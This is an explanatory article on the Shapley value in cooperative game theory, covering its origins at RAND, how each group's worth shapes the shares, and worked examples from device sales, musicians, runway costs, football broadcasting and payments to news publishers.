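# The Shapley value: dividing a payoff that team members can only produce together

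## A payoff that no member could produce alone

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among the members of a team who produced it together. It gives each member the average of what they add on joining the team, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published the rule in 1953 as part of his work in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what the others do. Economists have since used it to divide the costs of shared facilities, and political scientists use it to measure each party's power in a parliament. The need for such a rule is clearest when team members hold things that are worthless separately.

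Suppose that A and B each hold half of the parts for a device. A buyer will pay 100 for the working device and nothing for either half, and nobody else has the parts. A and B put the device together and sell it, which gives them 100 to divide.

### Two rules that fail

Paying each person what he or she could have made alone would leave the whole 100 undivided, because A and B each make 0 alone. Dividing the 100 in proportion to those amounts does not work either, because two zeros do not determine a proportion.

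The other obvious rule is to pay each person for the difference they made. Without B, the device does not work and the project loses 100. This loss is B's *counterfactual contribution*, the amount the finished result would lose if B left and the rest stayed. A's is also 100, by the same reasoning. Their contributions add up to 200, but there is only 100 to divide. If a project needs all of its n participants, each can truthfully claim the whole payoff, and the claims add up to n times that payoff.

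This problem also arises outside business. The essay *Shapley values*, which argues for using the rule to measure charitable impact, describes Alice and Bob each giving $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units, so their claims add up to 30. In another example, a charity, an evaluator that researched it, a philosopher who made it popular and a donor who gave $5,000 together save one life. The person would have died if any of the four had been missing, so each can claim one life, and the claims total four.

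Each of these claims is true on its own, but adding them counts the same 100 twice, because the calculations for A and B each assume that the other member is in place.

Dividing every claim by the number of claimants gives A and B a sensible 50 each, but the method fails in other cases. The essay's counterexample is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented separately at about the same time. Without either one, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so both counterfactual contributions are 0, and rescaling them cannot give either man a share. A rule that works for both cases has to consider what smaller combinations could do, as well as what happens when one person leaves the finished team.

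### The terms, with A and B's numbers

A *member* is one of the parties with a claim on the payoff, here A or B. Members can be people, firms or foundations, and game theorists call them "players". A *group*, or "coalition" in game theory, is any set of one or more members. A and B can form three groups: A alone, B alone, and both together.

The *worth* of a group is the payoff that it could produce without the others. It is usually written v(S) for a group S, so for the device v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 and v(A, B) = 100. A group with no members has a worth of 0. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) defined worth a little more strictly, as the amount a group can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He also noted that a single number per group makes sense only if the members measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely to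 one another, as they can with money.

The rule uses no facts about the team other than these worths. If A spent a year on one half and B found the other in a drawer, the worths are still 0, 0 and 100.

A member's *marginal contribution* to a group is how much the group's worth rises when that member joins. B adds 0 by joining the empty group and 100 by joining A, so B has two marginal contributions, one for each group B could join. B's counterfactual contribution of 100 is the one B makes by joining last.

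An *all-needed team* produces the whole payoff when every member takes part and nothing otherwise. A and B are the smallest example. In the literature this is the "unanimity game".

### Averaging over the order of arrival

Suppose A and B enter an empty workshop one at a time, and each collects the increase in worth that their arrival causes. They can arrive in two orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
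|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A and B each hold half of a device. Whoever arrives first adds nothing, because half a device is worth nothing alone, and whoever arrives second completes it and adds 100. Each member arrives second in one of the two possible orders, so each adds 50 on average, which is their Shapley value.

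The shares add up to 100 because, in any single order, the worth rises from 0 to 100 as members arrive, and each increase goes to exactly one person. The amounts in every row therefore total 100, and so do their averages. Counterfactual contributions add up to more than 100 because they treat every member as the last to arrive, though only one member can be last in any order.

The same argument applies to any team whose members are all needed. Only the last member to arrive adds anything, and each of n members is last in 1/n of the orders, so each gets 1/n of the payoff. Three members can arrive in six orders, and each is last in two, so each gets a third. The four parties needed for the saved life get credit for a quarter of a life each. Shapley's own example, in the 1967 paper, was a market in gloves, in which a matching pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. If one person owns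 a right glove and another owns a left one, each person's Shapley value is 50 cents.

The averaging does not assume equal shares, and a less symmetrical team gets unequal ones. In the vaccination example from *Shapley values*, an Indian state government's programme vaccinates 3 million of the state's 10 million people. A non-profit then sends out reminders, and the number rises to 3.5 million. Reminders without a programme would vaccinate nobody. If the government arrives first, it adds 3 million and the non-profit adds 0.5 million. If the non-profit arrives first, it adds nothing and the government adds 3.5 million. The averages are 3.25 million for the government and 0.25 million for the non-profit, so the two split equally only the 0.5 million vaccinations that needed both of them. A general formula does the same averaging for teams of any size.

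The rule deliberately ignores the order in which the team actually came together, so A gets no extra credit for having been there first. *Shapley values* gives a version of the donation story in which Alice waits until Bob has paid, then adds her $1,000 and regards all 15 units of good as her own doing. Under the averaging, she and Bob get 7.5 units each, whoever pays first.

The arrival story also fails as a practical payment scheme, a point that *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) develops for teams in general. If A and B were paid their increases on arrival, each would get 0 for going in first and 100 for going in second, so both would wait outside. The division of 50 and 50 still holds, because A and B can agree on it and then assemble in any order. But people paid by the arrival rule would not turn up in the orders over which the formula averages, so those orders are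 only a method of calculation.

### Where the rule came from

Shapley worked out the rule at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He had gone there after Harvard and wartime service, during which he broke a Soviet weather code, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Theoretical Mathematics Finds Use in Economics*. A RAND memorandum of August 1951 contains an early form of the rule. *The Work*, a set of summaries by Krell, an applied mathematician who was at RAND with Shapley, describes a table in that memorandum. The table starts with a narrow class of three-player games and moves on to three-player games in general, which leads toward a formula for any number of players. Another RAND paper followed in 1952, and the published article in 1953.

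Shapley's original question was what taking part in a game is worth to a player, not how to share money fairly. The standard theory of games at the time came from the 1944 book in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the subject. It assumed that players can put a number on every prospect they might face. *A value for n-person games*, Shapley's 1953 article, begins with a gap in that theory. One such prospect is "the prospect of having to play a game", and the theory gave no way to put a number on it for most games of interest. Shapley supplied a number and showed that three simple conditions were enough to single it out. In *The Shapley value*, from their textbook, Maschler, Solan and Zamir put his question in terms of money, as how much a player would be willing to pay to take part.

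The 50 can be seen as the price of A's position in the game. An outsider who bought A's half of the device before A and B had discussed anything might end up with anywhere from 0 to 100, and the Shapley value of that position is 50. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, meaning one made in advance from the structure of the game alone.

Buyers can have good reason to disagree on the price. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proved that the Shapley value equals what a position is worth to someone only if that person is neutral to both ordinary and strategic risk. Ordinary risk is the risk in a coin toss, and a person neutral to it values an even chance of 0 or 100 at exactly 50. Strategic risk is the uncertainty of dealing with other people whose conduct follows no known odds. A buyer who expects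 B to outmanoeuvre them would be right to offer less than 50 for A's half.

### Dividing money, assigning credit and predicting a bargain

*Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988), which opens a volume of essays in Shapley's honour, notes that later writers had often reinterpreted his value and derived it from quite different assumptions. Three uses of the value are easy to confuse, and an argument that supports one can be irrelevant to another.

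The Shapley value is most simply used to divide money. A and B have 100 in an account and must decide how to split it. Their shares must add up to 100, and either of them can refuse. The same method divides costs. The applications Krell lists include aircraft landing fees and the costs of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power and flood-control agency. When real money is divided, what each side spent beforehand matters a good deal, but the worths of 0, 0 and 100 leave it out.

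Alice and Bob want to know how much of the 15 units of good each may claim in an annual report. Assigning this credit moves no money and needs nobody's consent, but the shares are meant to add up because readers will compare the reports and sum them. In the case of the saved life, suppose each of the four parties spends $5,000. Each can report a counterfactual cost of $5,000 per life, and a reader who added up the four reports would conclude that $20,000 had saved four people, when it saved one. Shapley shares give the actual cost, $20,000 per life, in every report. The counterfactual figure correctly measures what would have changed if a donor had withdrawn. Which of the two figures should guide a donor's choice of project is a separate dispute.

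To predict a bargain is to say what A and B will actually end up with, whether or not it is fair. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, a survey of the field, distinguishes solutions that recommend a payoff from solutions that predict one, and presents the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation. He adds that the distinction is not sharp, because several writers have designed bargaining procedures whose expected result is the Shapley value. He describes the one by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell at greatest length. In it, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, which takes effect if everyone accepts. If someone refuses, then with probability δ the talks restart with a new random proposer. Otherwise the proposer drops out with nothing and the rest continue without the proposer's resources.

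In the device example, suppose that A and B each expect 50 from a fresh round of the procedure. If A proposes and B refuses, B has a chance δ of a fresh round worth 50, and otherwise is left with half a device, which is worth 0. Refusing is therefore worth 50δ to B, so A offers B 50δ and keeps 100 − 50δ. When B proposes, the amounts are reversed. Each proposes half of the time, so each expects half of 100 − 50δ plus half of 50δ, which is 50, matching the assumption. If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 55 and the other gets 45. If δ is 0, the proposer gets everything, and the two possible outcomes match the two rows of the arrival table.

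*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) reaches the same averages in a different way. Members move in a random order, and any of them can reject the prices that earlier movers have proposed and start a new group with the members still to move. If everyone plays optimally, each member earns what he or she adds to the group of later movers. If A moves first, A adds 100 to B's group and earns 100, while B has no later movers to join and earns 0. If B moves first, the amounts are reversed, so each earns 50 on average.

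Both predictions depend on the random process favoring neither side. If A makes every offer in the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure, B can only wait for another offer from A, and B's share falls to zero. The Shapley value is still 50 each because the device hasn't changed. Someone who knows that A makes every offer could therefore recommend an even split while predicting that A will get all 100.

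## Listing the members and valuing every group

Calculating the Shapley value requires only a list of members and a worth for every group they could form. If two people accept this method but disagree about a split, they must disagree about who the members are or what some group could have done without the rest. The number of worths needed grows quickly, from 7 for three members to 1,023 for ten.

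### Who belongs on the list

A and B shared the 100 from their device, although it would have brought in nothing without a buyer. They could leave the buyer off the list because the price was already fixed, so the buyer pays 100 however they divide it. Suppose instead that nobody has agreed a price and that the device is worth 130 to the only possible buyer. A, B and the buyer are then an all-needed team of three with a payoff of 130, and each gets 43.33. To produce these shares, the buyer takes the device and pays 86.67, which A and B split equally.

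Something can be necessary to the payoff without being a member. A match lights only if someone strikes it and the air contains oxygen, so listing both as members would give each half the credit. Most people would credit whoever struck the match, since the oxygen would have been there anyway. Leaving oxygen off the list and treating it as available to every group expresses that judgment. Roads, electricity and contract law are usually treated the same way. Entering one contributor as two members, or two as one, can also change the shares.

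### Absent or replaced?

A's worth alone was 0 because nobody else had B's parts. Suppose a supplier will sell A a copy of B's half for 20, while nobody can copy A's half. Without B, A can buy the copy, sell the device and keep 80. B alone still has only half a device, which is worth 0. Together they still make 100, because they don't need the supplier.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
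|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 90 | 10 | 100 |

B's share falls from 50 to 10. B now only saves A the 20 that the copy would cost, and they split that saving equally. At any price below 100, B gets half the price of the copy. At 100 or more, the copy is not worth buying, and each gets 50 again.

A common objection to the rule depends on the same choice. Suppose an operation needs a surgeon and a nurse, and the patient dies if either is missing. The rule gives them equal credit because both are needed. Critics object that a hospital can usually find another nurse quickly but may have to postpone the operation without the surgeon. Some conclude that the formula should give more weight to people who are hard to find.

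The formula can stay the same, because each group's worth can reflect how easily the missing members could be replaced. Suppose a successful operation is worth 100, and the hospital could find a substitute nurse in time with probability 0.8 and a substitute surgeon with probability 0.1. The surgeon without this nurse is then worth 80 on average, and the nurse without this surgeon is worth 10. The surgeon adds 80 when arriving first and 90 when arriving second, for an average of 85. The nurse adds 10 or 20, for an average of 15. The hospital could also list every available nurse as a member and let them compete for the place.

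Equal credit is reasonable if the question is what these two people did together that day. The 85–15 split suits a hospital that wants to know how much it depends on each of them.

A group's worth also depends on when it is valued. If the supplier needs six weeks to make the copy and the buyer wants the device tomorrow, A has no substitute for B, and A's worth alone is back to 0. B would gain 40 by delaying the negotiation until that point, so A should settle the split before turning the supplier down.

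### Whether part of the job counts

A client will pay 90 for a three-chapter manual, of which A writes two chapters and B writes one. If the client would pay 30 for any finished chapter, A alone is worth 60 and B alone is worth 30, and their Shapley values are also 60 and 30. If the client would pay nothing for an incomplete manual, each alone is worth 0 and their Shapley values are 45 each. Requiring a complete manual therefore moves 15 from A to B, even though they write the same chapters in both cases.

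The contract often settles what an incomplete group is worth, since a clause on partial delivery sets the price of an unfinished job. Elsewhere it is a question of fact. The vaccination programme in India reached 3 million people without any reminders, so it would have been wrong to value every incomplete group at zero.

### When the others can react

If the supplier in the device example can also copy A's half, for 60, then B alone is worth 40 and A alone is still worth 80, so the Shapley values are 70 for A and 30 for B. But there is only one buyer. If A and B work separately and each buys a copy of the other's half, two devices compete for one sale. The values of 80 for A alone and 40 for B alone are therefore each correct only if the other member does not start a rival project.

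The standard theory assumes, as Serrano points out, that people outside a group cannot prevent it from achieving its payoff. When outsiders can interfere, the classic definition of a group's worth, the amount it can be sure of whatever everyone else does, still gives a definite number, but that number can be unreasonably low. Atay and Trudeau (2024) object in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* that this definition allows outsiders to hurt the group even at their own expense. They instead assume that outsiders act together for their own benefit, and compare what a group gets by choosing first with what it gets by choosing last.

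In one example, three people share a production facility in which each extra unit costs more than the one before. The first person alone has a value of 8 when choosing first. If the other two choose first, that value is 1 or 2, depending on which of two equally good plans they pick. It falls to 0 if, out of spite, they produce far more than they want.

The assumption used to value each person alone can change the final shares. Suppose C and D both need the same machine for an hour, and an hour's wait costs C 30 and D 10. C should go first, so the only cost to divide is D's 10. C pays D for waiting, and the Shapley value gives the amount once each person's worth alone is known. If each alone can assume being served first, both worths are 0, so they share the cost of 10 equally and C pays D 5. If each alone must assume being served last, C's worth is −30 and D's is −10. C then adds −30 by joining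 the group first and 0 by joining second, an average of −15, so C pays D 15.

Atay and Trudeau trace the lower payment to a queueing rule François Maniquet studied in 2003 and the higher one to a rule Youngsub Chun studied in 2006. They find an extra argument for Maniquet's rule, which never leaves a group better off than its best case alone or worse off than its worst case. Chun's rule can exceed the upper limit, and it does here. D receives 15 for a wait that costs 10 and comes out 5 ahead, but D's best case alone was to be served at once and come out even.

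In disputes over rivers, the choice of worths is a legal question. Under the international law doctrine of absolute territorial sovereignty, a country owns the water that enters the river on its territory. Under the doctrine of unlimited territorial integrity, it may use any water that flows through. Atay and Trudeau note that economists have built a different set of worths from each doctrine, so two neighbours could accept the same theory of fair division and still disagree about which doctrine should determine the worths.

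#### Why one number per group is not enough

With three or more members, what a group can earn may also depend on whether the people outside it work together. *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2007) gives an example in which members 1, 2 and 3 produce 24 together. Members 1 and 2 produce 12 as a pair, members 1 and 3 produce 13, and members 2 and 3 produce 14. Members 2 and 3 each produce nothing alone. Member 1 alone gets 9 by free-riding if the other two work as a pair, but 0 if all three separate.

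The worth of member 1 alone could therefore be 0 or 9. If it is 0, the Shapley values of the three members are 7.5, 8 and 8.5, and if it is 9, they are 10.5, 6.5 and 7.

A full description, which game theorists call a "partition function", gives each group's worth under every arrangement of the outsiders. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, give treaties, mergers and cartels as cases that need one. What countries gain by signing a treaty, for example, depends on whether the countries that stay out form a bloc of their own. But the Shapley formula takes only one number per group, so the partition function has to be reduced to that form first. *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (2019) covers five extensions of the value to such games, and four of them amount to making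 this reduction and then applying the ordinary formula.

There are several ways to do the reduction. De Clippel and Serrano use the case where all outsiders stay separate as their reference point, so member 1 gets 7.5. Macho-Stadler and colleagues average over the possible arrangements, weighting each by its probability of forming. With two outsiders, each arrangement has a weight of one half, so member 1 alone is worth 4.5 and gets 9.

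The methods can differ more sharply in large teams. In another of de Clippel and Serrano's examples, 101 members produce 1 together, and one of them could also produce 1 alone, but only if the other 100 all stayed apart. Their reference value gives that member 2/101, about twice anyone else's share. Averaging gives that member almost exactly 1/101, because it puts very little weight on the case where all 100 stay apart. De Clippel and Serrano call this near-equal split counterintuitive, given how different the member's position is, but averaging makes some sense if one thinks that some of the 100 would almost certainly team up.

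Shapley's axioms, the conditions that single out his value, do not settle the matter. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) proves that they again lead to a unique value, but only after someone has defined a marginal contribution for these games. That means deciding whether a member who leaves a group stays alone or joins another one, which is the point in dispute. De Clippel and Serrano recommend a range instead, and in the example above their conditions put member 1 between 7.5 and 10.5.

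Sometimes the dispute makes no difference to the split. If each of the three members could free-ride and collect 9, the advantages would cancel out, and a wide class of methods would all give 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The team might still not form, since member 1 would do better by staying out and collecting 9.

### Payoffs that cannot move or cannot be split

Valuing each group with a single number also requires that members can transfer the payoff freely. Serrano explains that without money or a similar currency, each group needs a list of all the combinations of individual payoffs it could reach. He says there is no single way to extend the Shapley value to that case and names three main extensions.

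Suppose a laboratory offers E and F 12 hours on a machine if they agree how to share them. An hour is worth 2 to E and 1 to F. If they can pay each other, E should take all 12 hours, worth 24 to E, and pay F 12. They can't use this arrangement if payments are impossible.

Shapley's own extension, published in 1969, handles this by choosing a weight for each member to put their gains on a common scale. The procedure, as Aumann (1983) describes it in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, multiplies each member's payoffs by that member's weight, calculates the ordinary Shapley value of the result, and accepts it only if the members can reach that division without payments. For E and F, weights of 1 and 2 work. Each hour is then worth 2 on the common scale whoever uses it, so the total is 24 and each member gets 12, or 6 hours. In their own terms, E gains 12 and F gains 6,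 half of the 12 that F would have gained if E could pay.

Critics have often asked what the weights mean. Aumann responded by deriving the same solution from axioms that do not involve weights, though he acknowledged that the solution had been controversial.

Some payoffs cannot be split. If A and B want to keep their device instead of selling it, only one of them can have it. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that two of Shapley's axioms must then be dropped. Symmetry requires equal treatment of members who contribute equally, which is impossible with one device. Additivity requires the division of two combined projects to equal the sum of their separate divisions, so if A gets the first device, A would also get the second.

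Their replacement rounds each member's Shapley value up or down to a whole number, and the hard part is deciding whose to round up. In one of their examples, voters' support for a three-seat committee entitles three right-wing parties to two seats between them and two left-wing parties to one. The Shapley values are two-thirds of a seat for each right-wing party and half a seat for each left-wing one. Rounding up the three largest values would give the right all three seats. Czarnecki and colleagues instead assign one seat at a time and recalculate the worths after each. Once two right-wing parties have seats, the third is no longer entitled to one, so the last seat goes to the left.

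Rounding Shapley values to whole items cannot satisfy everyone. Suppose that any two of four people can produce one indivisible item, and all four can produce two. Each person's Shapley value is half an item. However the two items are divided, at least two people get nothing, although they could have produced one item together.

### Three ways to pay for the same news

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, October 2026) applies these choices to real payments. When a search engine answers a question with text written by AI, it draws on news reports whose publishers may get no visit from the reader. The paper examines how to divide a fixed payment for each answer among the publishers whose facts the answer contains. It compares three rules and proves that each is a Shapley value. The first splits the money for each fact equally among all publishers that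 reported it, the second pays only the publisher that reported it first, and the third pays publishers for being indispensable to a complete answer.

In the smallest useful example, an answer contains two facts. Publisher X reported one fact first and Y repeated it, while only Z reported the other. Each of the three rules corresponds to a different definition of what a group of publishers is worth.

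| Worth of a group | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the facts that its members reported | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of the facts that its members reported first | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 if its members reported every fact, otherwise 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The top and bottom rows differ only in whether a partial answer counts. Mobius and colleagues connect them with a formula where a reader who has seen a fraction x of the facts has satisfaction x^α. When α is 1, every fact counts the same, which gives the top row. As α grows, an incomplete answer becomes nearly worthless, and the shares approach the bottom row.

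In a test on 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran, established news organisations with large reporting staffs would receive 41.9% of the money under equal sharing and 49.6% under the indispensability rule. Under the first-report rule, which counts only the first report, they would receive between 46.3% and 49.6%, depending on how missing publication times are handled. The choice of rule mattered more to individual publishers. One broadcaster's share rose from 0.62% under equal sharing to 4.70% under the first-report rule, while more than a third of the contributing publishers would get nothing under that rule.

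The list of members mattered even more than the choice of rule. When Mobius and colleagues counted only the publishers whose articles the search engine had retrieved for a given query, 86.2% of the facts seemed to have a single source, compared with 27.2% across all the articles they had collected. The short list left out most of the publishers that had reported the same facts. With that list, the established organisations' share under equal sharing was 53.8%, about 12 points higher than with all the publishers, and the three rules gave them almost the same amount.

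Each rule satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own definition of worth, so the axioms give no basis for choosing among them. The first-report rule shows how little it can mean for a division to be a Shapley value. Its worths imply that Y's copy of the story is useless to a reader even when X's original is unavailable, which Mobius and colleagues concede is false if taken literally. The rule uses its intended payments as the worths, instead of what Y could supply without X.

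Anyone can produce any division this way. Someone who wants A to get 90 and B to get 10 of the money for the device can declare that A alone could earn 90 and B alone could earn 10, and the Shapley value will give them those shares. The supplier's offer led to the same shares, but A and B could have checked that offer by calling the supplier.

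## Calculating the shares

Once people agree on the members and on what every group is worth, they can calculate the shares by arithmetic alone. They can average each member's contribution over the orders of arrival (as in the device example), add up over groups, or break the payoff into joint surpluses and split each one equally among the members who produce it. All three methods give the same shares, and splitting the joint surpluses is usually the quickest by hand.

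### The formula by orders and by groups

Game theorists write the Shapley value of member i as φᵢ. For a team of n members, with P for the group that is already there when i arrives, the average over orders is:

φᵢ = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

The square brackets hold i's marginal contribution. Any of the n members can come first, any of the other n − 1 second, and so on, so the number of possible orders is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, written n! and read "n factorial". Two members have 2 possible orders, three have 6 and ten have 3,628,800. Dividing by n! gives every order the same weight.

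Most of these orders repeat a calculation. If i arrives fourth, the amount that i adds depends on which three members are already there, and the order in which they came makes no difference. It saves work to go through the groups that i could find on arrival:

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of members in S. They can arrive in s! orders before i, and the n − s − 1 members who come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. Multiplying the two gives the number of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. By convention 0! is 1, which covers the cases where nobody comes before i or nobody comes after. Dividing by n! gives the probability of this happening. Standke and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, describe it as the chance that a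 random draw picks the members of S first, then i, then everyone else.

The weight on member i's contribution to a group of size s is 1/n divided by the number of groups of size s that the other members could form. When members arrive in random order, member i is equally likely to arrive in any of the n positions, and for a given position, every group of the right size is equally likely to have arrived first. In a team of three, joining the empty group has a weight of 1/3, joining each of the other two members alone has 1/6, and joining both has 1/3.

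A negotiator can use these weights to see which worths are most important to get right. In a team of ten, member i's worth alone and counterfactual contribution each have a weight of 1/10 in i's share. The other nine members can form 126 groups of four, and i's contribution to each of those groups has a weight of only 1/1,260.

When a team of n people can produce the payoff only if every member takes part, member i adds something only when joining the group of everybody else. That group has a weight of (n − 1)! × 0! / n!, or 1/n, so the formula gives the same equal shares as the argument about who arrives last.

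### Splitting joint surpluses

The joint surplus of a group is the part of its worth that none of its smaller groups accounts for. To calculate it, start with the smallest groups and work up. A single member's joint surplus is simply what that member is worth alone. A pair's is its worth minus what the two are worth alone. For a group of three, subtract the three solo worths and the joint surpluses of the three pairs, and continue in the same way up to the full team. In symbols, with d(S) for the joint surplus of S:

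d(S) = v(S) − sum of d(T) over all smaller groups T within S

Each member then gets an equal part of the joint surplus of every group that he or she belongs to:

φᵢ = sum over all groups S that include i of d(S) / s

In *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, Wei and Wei (2025) trace this form to a 1963 article by the economist John Harsanyi, who called the surplus a dividend.

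In the device example, once a supplier could copy B's half, B saved A 20. This saving was a joint surplus, so the two split it equally.

The method agrees with the averages because each group behaves like a small all-needed team. As the full team assembles, a group's joint surplus appears at the moment when the last of its members arrives. Each of its s members is last among them in the same number of orders, so each collects 1/s of the surplus on average. (Why an equal division of each surplus is also fair is a question for the axioms.)

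#### Three musicians

De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, give an example in which three musicians can earn $900 by playing an event as a trio. As duos, musicians 1 and 2 would earn $800, 1 and 3 would earn $600, and 2 and 3 would earn $400. None of them can play the event alone.

Because the soloists earn nothing alone, each duo's joint surplus is its whole fee. The three duo surpluses add up to 1,800, but the trio earns only 900, so the trio's joint surplus is 900 − 1,800 = −900.

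| Group | Worth | Joint surplus | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 400 | |
| 1 and 3 | 600 | 600 | 300 | | 300 |
| 2 and 3 | 400 | 400 | | 200 | 200 |
| All three | 900 | −900 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Share | | | 400 | 300 | 200 |

A negative joint surplus corrects for counting the same evening three times and doesn't mean that the trio is a bad idea. The musicians could earn the full 1,800 in duo fees only if each could play in two duos at once, so the last row deducts the excess equally from their shares.

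Listing the six orders gives the same shares.

| Order of arrival | Musician 1 adds | Musician 2 adds | Musician 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 800 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 300 | 200 |

Joint surpluses also show who gains when a group's worth changes. Suppose musicians 2 and 3 could charge 460 as a duo instead of 400. Their joint surplus rises by 60, and the trio's falls by 60 because the trio's fee hasn't changed. Musicians 2 and 3 each gain 30 from the duo's surplus and lose 20 from the trio's, so each is 10 better off, while musician 1 loses 20. Musician 1 therefore has a reason to dispute what the other two could earn as a duo. If the trio's fee rose by 60 instead, no other group's surplus would change, and each musician would get 20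 more.

Musicians 1 and 2 might not accept these shares, because together they get 700 but could earn 800 as a duo.

### Separate projects add up

Many teams work on several projects that do not affect one another. A group's worth is then the sum of its worth in each project, and each member's total share is the sum of his or her shares from each project. This makes some large problems easy, because only groups that have a project together have a joint surplus.

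#### Co-authored papers

Suppose G has written one paper alone, one with H, and one with H and K, and each paper counts as 1. If a paper counts for a group only when the group includes all its authors, each paper is the joint surplus of its authors, who split it equally. G gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 papers. H gets 0.83 and K gets 0.33, and the total is 3.

Credit for a paper is commonly divided equally among its authors. Karpov (2014), in *Equal weights coauthorship sharing and the Shapley value are equivalent*, justifies this practice by its equivalence with the Shapley value. Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu (2019), in *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability*, set out two of Karpov's definitions of what a group of authors is worth. A paper counts in the "full obligation" game only if the group includes all its authors, and in the "full credit" game if the group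 includes at least one.

Both definitions lead to the same shares. Under full obligation, the last of a paper's authors to arrive adds the paper to the group's total, and under full credit, the first one does. In a random order of arrival, each author is as likely as any co-author to be first, and as likely to be last, so they share the paper equally under both definitions.

This is a weaker justification for equal credit than it sounds, because both definitions treat a paper's coauthors as interchangeable, so equal shares follow from the way the worths are defined. A scientist who designed the study gets the same credit as one who joined for the last experiment. Istrate and colleagues similarly complain that the method cannot distinguish a productive collaboration from the benefit of appearing beside a famous scientist. They add, with regret, that some countries, including Romania, have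 used slightly modified versions of the measure to set minimum publication standards for academic posts.

The two definitions do give different shares if a co-author is unreliable. Suppose that G always does the work and H does it half of the time. Under full obligation, a joint paper appears half of the time, and G and H get 0.25 each. Under full credit, G can always produce the paper without H. G adds 1 when arriving first and 0.5 on average when arriving second, so G gets 0.75 and H gets 0.25. H's unreliability therefore lowers G's share by a quarter of a paper under full obligation and raises it by a quarter under full credit.

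#### Runways

As with papers under full credit, the first arrival can determine who causes a cost. Wei and Wei give the formula that Littlechild and Owen published in 1973 for an airport whose users need runways of different lengths. Suppose three airlines need runways that would cost 6, 10 and 16 million. The airport builds only the longest, and the first airline to arrive that needs a given stretch causes its cost.

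All three airlines need the first stretch of runway, which costs 6 million, so each pays 2 million for it. Two of them need the next stretch, which costs 4 million, so they pay 2 million each. Only one needs the last stretch, so it pays the full 6 million. The three airlines therefore pay totals of 2, 4 and 10 million, and nobody has to value the seven groups separately.

#### Football broadcasting

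*Sharing the revenues from broadcasting sport events* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2019) studies a league in which every club plays every other club at home and away. It defines the worth of a group of clubs as the revenue from the matches its members play against one another. Each match needs both clubs, so the Shapley value splits its revenue equally between them. Since the matches are separate projects, each club's total share is half of the revenue from its own matches.

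In their example, each viewer brings in 1. Each match between clubs 1 and 2 has 1,200 viewers, each match between clubs 1 and 3 has 1,030, and each match between clubs 2 and 3 has 230. Each pair plays two matches, so the pairs' joint surpluses are 2,400, 2,060 and 460. The three clubs together produce no further surplus. Each pair's surplus is split equally between its two clubs, which gives clubs 1, 2 and 3 shares of 2,230, 1,430 and 1,260 out of a total of 4,920.

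No group of clubs could earn more by leaving to form its own league. The group would keep only the revenue from matches among its members, and under the split they already receive all of that plus half the revenue from their matches against other clubs. *The economics of sportscast revenue sharing* (2026) confirms that this always holds when the two clubs in each match split its revenue equally.

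One objection is that some viewers follow a club and would watch it against any opponent. The same audience figures would arise if club 1 had 1,000 fans who watched all its matches, club 2 had 200 and club 3 had 30. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero analyse a rule for this case called "concede-and-divide", which credits each club with its own fans' viewing and divides the remaining audience equally. It gives the clubs 4,000, 800 and 120 respectively.

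The two results differ because they assume different worths. The even split of each match assumes that a club's fans are worth nothing without that particular opponent. If club 1 could take its 1,000 fans to four matches against other opponents, it would be worth 4,000 alone, and the Shapley value would also be 4,000, 800 and 120. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero treat the two results as the ends of a plausible range, since the size of an audience isn't enough to tell why people watched. When they tried to match the payments in Spain's top league, they came close by sharing a quarter of the money by their rules, a quarter by sporting performance, and the remaining half equally.

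### Teams too large to value completely

A league of 20 clubs has only 190 pairs to consider, because each match involves two clubs. Without such a structure, a team of 20 has 2^20 groups, or 1,048,576 including the empty one, and each additional member doubles the number. At one minute per group, valuing them all would take about two years.

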